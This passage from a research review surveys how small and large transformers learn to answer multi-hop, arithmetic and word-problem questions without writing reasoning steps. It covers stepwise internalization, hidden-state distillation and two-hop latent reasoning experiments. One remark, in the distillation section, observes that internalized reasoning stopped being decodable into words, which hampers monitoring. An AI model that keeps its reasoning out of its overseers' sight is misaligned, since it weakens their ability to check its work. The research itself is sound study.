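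They tested the idea on small transformers, using networks of 100 yes-or-no variables in which some variables influence others. Each training sample listed only variables close together in the network, and some strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. For those pairs, the models estimated probabilities much more accurately when they first wrote values for the variables in between. Writing steps made little difference when the samples contained nearly all the variables. When the samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the models learned no reliable links to combine.

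Direct answers were almost perfect for related pairs that did appear together in the local samples, which is encouraging for internalization. A model could reason from France to Paris to an oceanic climate once, and its developers could then train it on the question and answer alone, as Yu and colleagues did when they discarded the intermediate text. The model would then have seen France and an oceanic climate together in training. But if it only memorizes the new pair, it gains one answer, and the number of possible pairs grows very quickly with the length of the chain.

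### How much data each extra hop needs

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth with invented facts. Its larger dataset has 500 people in five groups of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", that lead to people in the next group. A question like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" takes two hops, meaning two lookups where the second depends on the first. All questions start with someone in the first group.

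The researchers trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, from random weights. Its training data contained all the facts and a sample of the questions with their final answers, but no intermediate steps. They then tested it on questions it had not seen:

| Hops | Facts these questions draw on | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
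| 2 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 6,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each hop adds 2,000 facts but multiplies the number of questions by 20, because any of the 20 relations can come next. "Enough" means the smallest amount they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy. They tried only a few amounts, none below 20,000, so the tenfold increases are approximate.

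Training can therefore find hidden steps by itself, at least for up to four lookups. With two million training questions, the model answered the unseen four-hop questions with 100% accuracy. Its training data lacked seven-eighths of all possible questions, so it must have learned to combine facts. But with one million questions, it got only 6.3% right. If each further hop also needed ten times as much data, ten hops would take about two trillion questions, though nobody has tested that. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 didn't reduce the amount of data needed on this dataset. On a smaller dataset, the amount needed grew in a similar way for models with up to 770 million parameters.

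Yao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of combinations of relations rather than the number of facts in each chain. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop questions too. This fits their explanation, because the restriction leaves only 40,000 possible questions, as many as in the two-hop task. However, the first two hops then always lead from a given person to the same result, so the model could have memorized those 100 results and worked out only the last two hops.

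The number of layers matters as well. On the smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations, the researchers trained shallower models on amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

In these tests, a model needed about one layer more than the number of hops to get at least 95% of answers right. To see how the 12-layer model found its answers, the researchers replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from a question that had a different person at one point in the chain. If the right answer became much less likely, the model was using that person's identity at that layer. The person reached after one hop mattered most in layer 1, the next person in layers 2 and 3, and later people in deeper layers, which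 shows that the model was following the chain in order.

In principle, it could have combined the relations in pairs, like the shuffles, and used fewer rounds. But "the teacher of the instructor" is a table with an entry for every person, which takes far more room to store than one name. Yao and colleagues used this to prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits in each of the model's numbers, d is the length of its vectors, and H is the number of attention heads, the units in each layer that gather information from other positions. The proof assumes that the person named in the question doesn't affect which positions the heads gather information from, and it applies only to some sets of relations. For a model the size of the paper's with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains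 of more than about 1.2 million hops. The evidence that each hop needs about one more layer comes from the experiments.

Yao and colleagues reduced the data needed by training the model on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop questions, and finally four-hop ones. The model then needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million, and 232,000 questions in all. Mixing the shorter questions in from the start helped only a little. The shorter questions supply some of the missing supervision because their answers can be bridge entities, or unstated middle items, in longer questions. For example, the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is the answer to a two-hop question and a bridge entity in longer ones. The researchers examined the model during training and found that it learned the early lookups first and built the later ones on top of them, much as the layers do in Log-ICoT. The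 model still needed more data for each added hop, from 40,000 three-hop questions to 100,000 four-hop ones.

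## What happens when a model is trained to leave out its reasoning steps?

Most of the early experiments on internalization, in 2023 and 2024, used multiplication and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take a few lines of arithmetic. The models were small even then, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments are still useful for comparing three versions of the same model: one that writes its steps, one trained to leave them out, and one trained only on questions and answers.

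### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng and colleagues began with a teacher, a GPT-2 model that had learned to write out its reasoning steps. Each of the teacher's 12 layers produces a vector at every token the teacher writes. The reasoning for a four-digit multiplication takes 47 tokens, which makes 564 vectors, too many for a student model to reproduce in one pass. The researchers therefore kept one vector per layer, taking the first layer's vector from the first token and each higher layer's vector from a later token.

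The student first learned to answer using these vectors in place of its own hidden states at the end of the question. A second network, the emulator, then learned to predict the vectors from the question alone. Finally, the researchers joined the emulator to the student and trained both on questions and answers, no longer requiring the emulator's vectors to match the teacher's.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of vectors. When all 12 came from the first token, before the teacher had worked anything out, accuracy on four-digit products was 29.9%, about the same as with no help. Vectors taken along the diagonal gave 100% on the same validation problems.

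Word problems added a difficulty because they often have more than one correct solution. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator trained to match both solutions predicts the average of two vectors, which corresponds to neither. Letting the emulator choose between alternatives raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on GSM8K from 11.2% to 20.2%.

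The method also needed a lot of data. Deng and colleagues generated 808,000 multiplication problems of each size and used GPT-4 to expand GSM8K's roughly 7,000 training problems to 378,000.

| Model | Task | Answers only | Hidden-state distillation | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 4 × 4 digits | 29% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 × 5 digits | 1% | 10% | 100% |
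| GPT-2 Small | GSM8K | 13% | 20% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | 4 × 4 digits | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5 × 5 digits | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | GSM8K | 17% | 22% | 44% |

On five-digit products, the 24-layer model succeeded and the 12-layer model failed. Later work showed that 12 layers are enough, although the researchers had suggested that the 12-layer model might have too few layers for the intermediate calculations.

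The last stage of training, which let the system depart from the teacher's vectors, raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on GSM8K from 9.4% to 21.9%. Before that stage, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into words that looked like the teacher's steps, but afterwards they no longer could. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor internalized reasoning by decoding it.

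### Deleting the steps from the front

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced stepwise internalization, a simpler method that worked better and didn't use the teacher or the emulator. They trained a model to write all its steps, then deleted the steps a few tokens at a time, starting with the earliest, and kept training as the text got shorter.

Their example is 12 × 34. The model reads and writes every number with the last digit first, so the question is "2 1 × 4 3". The intermediate steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, written as "8 4" and "0 6 3", and the answer, 408, is written as "8 0 4".

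| Stage | Working the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (nothing) | 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the model has to know the first partial product without writing it, but it still writes the second. By stage 6, it has to produce the answer straight from the question. If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of working, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens deleted so far, training minimizes

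−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

When s = 0, this is ordinary chain-of-thought training. When s = m, the model trains on answers alone, but it starts from weights that could already do nearly all of the task.

The researchers deleted eight tokens per epoch, or pass through the training data. The working for a nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens, so removing it took about 31 epochs. Training was unstable because each deletion suddenly changed what the model had to predict. Part of the instability came from the optimizer, which updates the weights and scales each update using a running record of past gradients. Each deletion made this record out of date, so the researchers reset it. They also deleted at least one extra token in about 2% of cases, which gave the model some early training on the next stage.

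Both measures were necessary. With both in place, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication briefly fell to zero but then recovered. Without the extra deletions, it fell to zero after about 50 tokens had been deleted and stayed there. Without the resets, the same happened after about 100. Training also failed when 16 tokens were deleted per epoch. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting point, but the model learned the task in only one of them.

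Deleting reasoning steps from the end was much worse than deleting them from the start. Deng, Choi and Shieber suspect that the early steps are easier to absorb because the model can spread them over all the positions in the question. The late steps depend on the early ones, and the model has few positions left in which to compute them.

| Model | Task | Answers only | Stepwise internalization | Written steps |
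|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4 × 4 digits | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 × 5 digits | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 × 7 digits | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 × 9 digits | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8K | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | GSM8K | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 38% | 51% | 68% |

After being trained to leave out its reasoning steps, the smallest GPT-2 model multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly, 11 times as fast as when it wrote out the working. The same 12-layer model reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit numbers with hidden-state distillation, so that result reflected the training method rather than a lack of depth. Writing the answer backwards also helps, because the first digit then requires only one product and the model gets another forward pass for each digit that follows.

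The method reached a limit at eleven digits, where GPT-2 Small failed once all the reasoning steps were removed. With only some of them removed, it still got more than 70% of the answers right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

The method worked less well on word problems, even though their written steps were much shorter, with a median of about 20 tokens. Writing out the steps raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 30 percentage points, and the model kept 13 of those points when trained to leave the steps out. Phi-3 kept 3 of 46. Every nine-digit multiplication follows the same procedure, whereas each word problem needs its own sequence of operations, which is probably why the word problems were harder despite their shorter steps. Mistral's 51% was higher than the 44% that GPT-4 scored at the time without written steps, but GPT-4 scored 91% with them.

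A model can also learn fast multiplication without seeing any written steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber mention earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of short and long problems. The short problems seem to have taught the model parts of the long ones, like the two-hop questions that Yao and colleagues used to prepare a model for longer chains. This method is specific to arithmetic, though, whereas stepwise internalization could be tried on any task with a written chain of thought.

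### Training on the answers that slow reasoning produces

Yu and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-2-70B-chat in a single stage on the final answers it had reached by a slow method. They used no correct answers written by people. To filter out errors, they had the model answer each question several times and took the majority answer, or changed the question in a way that should not affect the answer and discarded the question if the answer changed.

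They tested four slow methods. The first rephrases the question before answering it. The second rewrites the question to remove biased or irrelevant material. The third judges two replies by listing criteria, scoring both replies on each one and averaging the scores. The fourth is ordinary chain of thought.

| Slow method | Task | Direct answer | Slow method | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
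| Rephrasing | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrasing | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Removing bias | Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Separate criteria | Agreeing with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The judging task had the largest reduction in tokens. The slow method used about 2,100 tokens for each decision and the distilled model used four, yet the distilled model agreed with people more often. The researchers had the slow method judge each pair of replies in both orders and kept only the pairs where it picked the same winner both times for training. This filtering helps explain how the distilled model could outperform the method it learned from. On test pairs, the slow method still changed its verdict with the order 30% of the time, while the distilled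 model did so 12% of the time.

Some of the gains had little to do with slow reasoning. Training the model on its own direct answers to the last-letter task, filtered in the same way, raised its accuracy from 30% to 69.5%. More than half of the improvement to 98% may therefore have come from practising the task on consistent examples. On the coin flips, the same control reached 54.5%, so the slow method did provide something that the direct answers lacked. But the distilled model still wrote about 50 tokens per coin-flip question, when a yes or no would do, and it may have done some of its reasoning in that text.

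Mathematics was the clear failure. Yu and colleagues say that GSM8K needs a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks, and the results support this. A model can pick out last letters or score separate criteria in parallel, but the steps in a word problem usually depend on earlier results. However, the experiment was a weak test of what is possible, because it used only 7,461 training questions and 43% of the answers were wrong. GPT-2 Small, which is about 600 times smaller than Llama-2-70B, got 13% after training on answers alone, because Deng and colleagues gave it fifty times as many problems. Training on answers can therefore do much better than the 7% in this experiment, though no version of it had come near the scores with written steps.

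### How a model multiplies without writing anything down

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analyzed the internals of a model that had internalized four-digit multiplication and compared it with one trained only on answers. Both had two layers, started from random weights and were trained on the same 80,800 problems. The internalized model got every test problem right, while the answer-only model got about 1% right, as did a 12-layer model also trained only on answers.

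To see what the model has to compute, take 12 × 34 again and add up the products of digits column by column, from the right:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, the total for column k is

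ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + ⌊ĉₖ₋₁ / 10⌋, where the sum runs over all i + j = k

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and the digit to write is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10. The model needs only ĉₖ to compute the current digit and the next carry. In a four-digit multiplication, the middle columns have up to four products each, plus a carry that depends on every column to the right.

The internalized model divides this work between its two layers. In the first layer, each attention head picks out one digit from each number, and the model stores information about their product in the vector at the current position. In the second layer, other heads gather the stored products for the column being computed. For example, the model needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ for the third digit of the answer. It stores a₂b₀ at the position of b₀ and the other two at the position of b₂. It stores two more products, needed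 for the carry, at the position of the first answer digit.

The model has therefore spread the written steps across the tokens of the question and the answer, using those tokens as storage, rather than assigning one step to each layer. This is how two layers can replace 46 tokens of written reasoning. It is also consistent with the suspicion that early steps are easier to absorb because all of the question's tokens are available to store them.

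Bai and colleagues also found that the internalized model arranges the ten digits in its vectors like the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A few sine and cosine waves account for nearly all of this structure. A circular arrangement suits arithmetic in which 9 is followed by 0. The model trained on answers alone shows no such pattern.

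That model quickly learns the two rightmost digits, which depend on few products, and the leftmost one, which needs only a rough estimate. It later learns the third digit from the right, but it never masters the four in the middle. Those four digits account for all of the remaining error, so further training is aimed entirely at them, yet they don't improve even after 60 epochs. As with parity, small changes to the weights don't lead to the missing part of the solution.

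The researchers solved the problem with a small addition to the training, which required the second layer's attention heads to predict the column total ĉₖ at each digit of the answer. The two-layer model then reached 99% without seeing a written step. The column totals are intermediate results, so the model still received the hidden steps during training, as numbers to predict instead of tokens to write. The researchers describe this as learning without supervision from a chain of thought, which is true in the sense that the training text contained no written steps.

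*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model that repeats one local operation needs just 321 parameters. This is a good point about multiplication, but it offers little help to language models because they receive problems as a line of text.

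### Attempts on larger models

Many current models offer a fast mode meant to skip the written reasoning, but in this mode they often write less reasoning instead of internalizing it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that open models still write reasoning words such as "wait" and "hmm" in their no-think modes.

A similar doubt applies to *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026), which trains a model on synthetic reasoning about long documents and then adds only a fraction of the resulting weight changes to the original model. The model writes out its reasoning when half of the change is added, but mostly gives short answers when only a quarter is. Those short answers are better when the prompt contains a marker that switches reasoning on, and the paper concludes that the model has internalized the reasoning. However, the short answers were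 about twice as long as the original model's (250 tokens against 124 in one comparison), so some of the benefit may come from the extra text.

Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) return to hidden states in *LoRi*. They noticed that a teacher's hidden states during reasoning vary along relatively few directions, and they train the student to match the teacher's overall statistics along those directions. They report accuracy approaching that of written steps on mathematical problems with LLaMA and Qwen models. Other methods, including *SIM-CoT* (2025), replace the written steps with extra vectors, so they do not aim for an immediate answer.

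*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative large attempt. It uses Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B on questions with a fixed set of options. For each of up to 39,279 training questions, the model writes two chains of reasoning. The researchers record the probability it gives every option at the end of each chain, then average the two results. If the model gives option A 90% after one chain and 70% after the other, the target is 80%. The same model then learns to give those probabilities in its first answer token, without the chain. Its training never uses correct answers from people, and a second term in the training objective keeps it close to its original behaviour.

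The researchers tested the models on about 11,000 questions from 36 existing datasets:

| Model | Direct answer | After distillation | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4% | 71.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |

On these averages, the distilled models do as well as the originals do with written reasoning, and the larger one answers in about a tenth of a second. But part of the gain comes from a change in how the researchers read the answer. The direct scores are for models that write out their decision, but reading the option probabilities from the original 27B model already brings it within a few points of 78%.

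The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of question. Distillation recovered most of the improvement from written reasoning when the task was to recognize what a customer wants, spot a harmful request or name an emotion. It recovered a quarter or less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test in many subjects. Duan and colleagues conclude that their method transfers the ability to weigh options but not the ability to compute intermediate results. Yu and colleagues had found the same division two years earlier, with a much weaker model and a fifth as many questions.

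Neither group showed its model any intermediate results, so their failures leave open what gradual deletion could achieve on a model of this size. *Large Decision Models* (2026), a similar project with Qwen3.8-27B as the teacher, also withholds the reasoning. It trains its students on labelled examples and records of how often the teacher chose each answer in four attempts. Without the steps, a larger model may not help much. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), where training on planning problems rewarded only the final result, the longest plans GPT-4o could learn to make silently were just two steps longer than those of a small eight-layer transformer.

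### How far the skill carries beyond its training

A distilled skill can carry over to new material. Yu and colleagues trained their judging model on one collection of conversations and tested it on another, where its agreement with people rose from 28% to 72%, above the slow method's 65%. Duan and colleagues found that the trained 27B model scored about seven points higher on newly written questions than the untrained version read in the same way. In both cases, the reasoning consisted mostly of weighing evidence.

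The evidence is less encouraging for step-by-step calculation. The multiplication data of Deng, Choi and Shieber contained numbers of only one length at a time, so their scores don't show how well the models handle other lengths. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, tested this directly with counters that wrap around. A counter of size 7 works like a clock with seven hours. The model reads up to 25 numbers from 0 to 6 and has to say where the hand ends up after moving forward by each one.

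Four-layer models failed when trained on answers alone and succeeded when they wrote out every position. Models that first learned to write every position and were then trained to leave out the steps one by one often succeeded too, some with a single layer. Each run ended either above 95% accuracy or at chance. For a fixed number of parameters, wide models with few layers did better than narrow ones with many, which again suggests that the steps end up side by side within a layer instead of stacked across layers.

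The researchers then tested the models with the same counters but chose input numbers whose sum was unusually high or low. Models that wrote their steps lost little accuracy. Internalized models often did much worse, including some that had been nearly perfect on ordinary inputs. Accuracy on the unusual inputs declined gradually as training removed more of the steps.

Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the cause is how a shallow model has to do the sum. A model that writes each position adds only two small numbers at a time, but one that answers at once may have to add many numbers before working out where the hand ends up. With 25 random numbers from 0 to 6, the total can be anything from 0 to 150, but it averages 75 and falls between 55 and 95 about 95% of the time. The training data would then include many totals near 75 and almost none near 140.

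Counter size also mattered, with sizes 11 and 13 harder to internalize than 14, 15 and 16. The researchers point out that a model can split a counter of size 15 into counters of size 3 and 5, track both at once and combine the results, but can't split a counter of prime size this way. This doesn't explain the result for 16, which can't be usefully split this way either.

A model can internalize its reasoning steps without losing the ability to write them out. In a further experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues dropped the gradual schedule and trained on a random mixture of chains of every length, with a hint in each example about how long the answer should be. Depending on the hint, the models could answer at once or write out the full chain. A developer could use such a model for quick answers and request the full chain for unusual problems, but would need a way to identify those problems that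 doesn't rely on the fast answer.

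## Can a model combine facts without writing down the link between them?

Researchers also want to know what a model can do without being trained to leave out its steps. The simplest case is a question that takes two facts to answer, and the standard example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The performer is John Lennon, the bridge entity, and his spouse is Yoko Ono. A model that must answer immediately has to identify Lennon within its layers or reach Yoko Ono some other way.

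### What a two-hop question tests

Two-hop questions are useful because researchers can also ask about each fact separately. If a model knows who performed *Imagine* and who John Lennon's spouse was, but can't name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, the cause isn't a lack of knowledge. The question requires no arithmetic or long procedure, and a few dozen layers should easily be enough for two lookups. If the same model answers correctly when it can write "John Lennon" first, it failed before only because it hadn't written down the link.

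In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick give a compact definition in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). Let x be the song, f(x) its performer and g(f(x)) the performer's spouse. The gap is the proportion of questions where the model gets both

x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x))

right, but gets x → g(f(x)) wrong. Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They found a considerable gap that did not shrink as the models got larger.

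The gap is still easy to find in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 chains of two facts. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions about either fact alone, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions, depending on the wording. A typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

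Right answers are harder to interpret than wrong ones. Many web pages mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so a model could connect the two directly without using Lennon. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, removed the crudest cases by deleting parts of the question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", it didn't need the full chain, so they dropped the question for that model. This filter doesn't catch answers that the model memorized from its training text. To rule those out, researchers have to control which facts appear together in training.

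### Real facts that rarely appear together

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used real facts but excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. In their example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "the United States" without working out that the year was 1984, because plenty of text mentions Johansson and the United States together. The researchers also removed questions that a model could get right by guessing a common answer.

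The results depended heavily on the kind of bridge. The best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. An overall score for two-hop questions is therefore hard to interpret unless you know what the bridges are. Models did far better when they could write out their reasoning. Yang and colleagues also found that models formed an internal representation of the bridge more often for the kinds of question they answered well.

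### Invented facts

Researchers can rule out memorized answers completely by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains of two facts, one naming a person's spouse and the other naming the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four already trained models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on these facts. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts of a chain were always in separate documents.

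For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps, so the models had plenty of examples of combining facts. The test used the other 243 chains. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and could combine them in writing, but their direct answers were no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure probabilities, the correct city was about as probable as a random city from another test question.

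They then made the task easier in several ways for Llama 3 8B:

| Where the two facts came from | Direct two-hop answers |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | At chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt with ten other chains | Above chance |
| One invented, one real | About 20% correct |

The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. The researchers point out that if Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, the model can learn to link Russ to Showing directly, without using Hay.

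Tests that pair an invented fact with a real one are more convincing. In one of 17 small datasets, the model learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and the test asked who created her favourite language. No earlier text could have connected her with Scala's creator. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it could have answered at most about 64% of the questions correctly by combining facts. It answered 20% correctly, which means it combined the facts in slightly less than a third of the cases where it knew both.

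An earlier version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), was more pessimistic. The later version warns that memorized answers can make a model seem better at silent reasoning than it is, while invented facts can make it seem worse. Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

Perhaps fine-tuning comes too late and the model needs to learn the skill during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with attributes such as a birthday, a workplace, a friend and an enemy. The models were 97% accurate on single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions like "When was Y's closest friend born?"

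The researchers then added text about two-hop facts to the pretraining data, but only for some of the people. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of those people and tested it on the rest:

| Added pretraining text | People covered by that text | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop facts with the friend's name | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop facts without the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
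| Both kinds, as sentences and as database entries | 76% | 1% |

The top row matters for internalization because text that names the friend is much like a written reasoning step. Training on thousands of such steps did not teach the model to answer without them. It also needed examples that left out the link, and those never helped it answer questions about people outside the added text. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, so they can't rule out that a modern model trained on far more varied text would learn something more general.

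### Training long after the model has memorized its data

A small transformer can learn a general rule for combining facts if it trains on enough combinations for long enough. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They kept 2,000 of the facts out of all combinations. They combined pairs of the other 38,000 into two-hop facts and trained the model on 273,600 of these.

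After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training data but had never got more than 9.2% of unseen combinations right. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on unseen combinations rose to almost 100%. This sudden improvement long after a model has memorized its training data is called grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain it by how much the model has to store. If the model memorizes everything, it must store the 40,000 single facts and the 273,600 combinations, or 313,600 items. If it looks up one fact and then the other, it needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but training also penalizes large weights, which slowly favours the solution that needs less storage. If this is right, more combinations per fact should speed up the change, and they did. With 18 combinations per fact instead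 of 7.2, the model reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished learning its training data.

But the model did not apply the rule to the 2,000 facts it had seen only on their own. It got none of their combinations right, even after two million training steps. This is consistent with the k-hop experiments of Yao and colleagues, whose model answered unseen questions about facts it had already seen combined in other training questions.

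The model did better on a comparison task. It learned an attribute such as age for each of 1,000 entities and had to pick the younger of two entities. This also takes two facts, and the model again needed very long training, but this time it could also compare entities whose ages had never appeared in a comparison.

The difference is that to compare two ages, the model can look up both at once, in the same layers, but to find the spouse of a song's performer, it has to find the performer first. Wang and colleagues found that the layers of their model up to the fifth identified the bridge, and the last three used it to find the answer. A fact used as the second hop therefore has to be stored in the last layers too, and training puts a copy there only if the fact has appeared as a second hop. Comparison needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers.

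Long training can also store the results of a search in the weights. In a harder version of the comparison task, the training data left out some entities' ages and gave only how they compared with others, so the model had to find entities that linked the two in the question. The trained transformer got 99.3% right. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, got no more than 38% right, where guessing would give 33%, even with the relevant facts in their prompts and with or without written reasoning. This is strong evidence that long training can produce fast answers, though only for one narrow body of facts.

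### Finding the bridge too late

Ordinary language models may have the same storage problem. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues found strong evidence that models identify the bridge but only moderate evidence that they then use it. Larger models were better only at the first step.

Biran and colleagues traced where this happens. They took the hidden state at one position in the question and put it into a different prompt, which asks the model to describe whatever is inserted there. If the model writes about John Lennon, the hidden state contained information about him. In the *Imagine* question, Lennon tends to appear in the early layers at the song's title. Information about him then moves to the end of the question, where Yoko Ono appears in later layers.

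Because of this order, a model can identify a person too late to look up a fact about them. Suppose a 32-layer model stores the fact about Lennon's marriage in layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12. By then the computation has passed layer 10, so the model can't use the fact without first writing "John Lennon".

The researchers tested this with a method they call back-patching. They ran the model on a question and saved the hidden state from a later layer, say layer 15. Then they ran the same question again and inserted the saved state at an earlier layer, say layer 5, so that the model had Lennon in time to use the fact in layer 10. They tried this on questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the position in the question.

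These figures probably overstate how often lateness is the cause. Biran and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some successes may be due to chance. They note that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

The timing evidence is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, Lennon and other bridges first appeared around layer 9 when the model answered correctly and around layer 12 when it didn't, as the explanation predicts. In Llama 2 13B, the layers hardly differed. And in 41% to 78% of the failures, depending on the model, the researchers could read the bridge at the expected position, so the model had often found the bridge and still answered incorrectly.

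Balesni and colleagues found stronger evidence that models don't fail only because they recall the first fact too late. If a model stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%, but their models did no better than guessing. The researchers also forced the right order by training facts about spouses into roughly the first 12 layers of Llama 3 8B and facts about birthplaces into the next 12. The model still couldn't combine them. They also trained an early layer to represent the bridge, which worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

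They suspect that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to represent Hay, the bridge, in a form suited to writing the word "Hay". To look up Hay's birthplace, the model may need a different form, like the one it builds when it reads the word.

Later experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, support this. The researchers repeated the set-up of Wang and colleagues and examined what the upper layers do with a single fact. The model had found the answer by the fifth of eight layers, and the remaining layers only converted it into an output, so they had not been trained to look up a fact from an internal representation. When the researchers trained the upper layers to do this, using single facts and no two-hop questions, the model became much better at the combinations it had failed on.

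Making the model run the same four layers twice also helped, because the second run uses the layers that had learned the lookups. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact had never been combined with another in training, and to 84% when neither fact had been.

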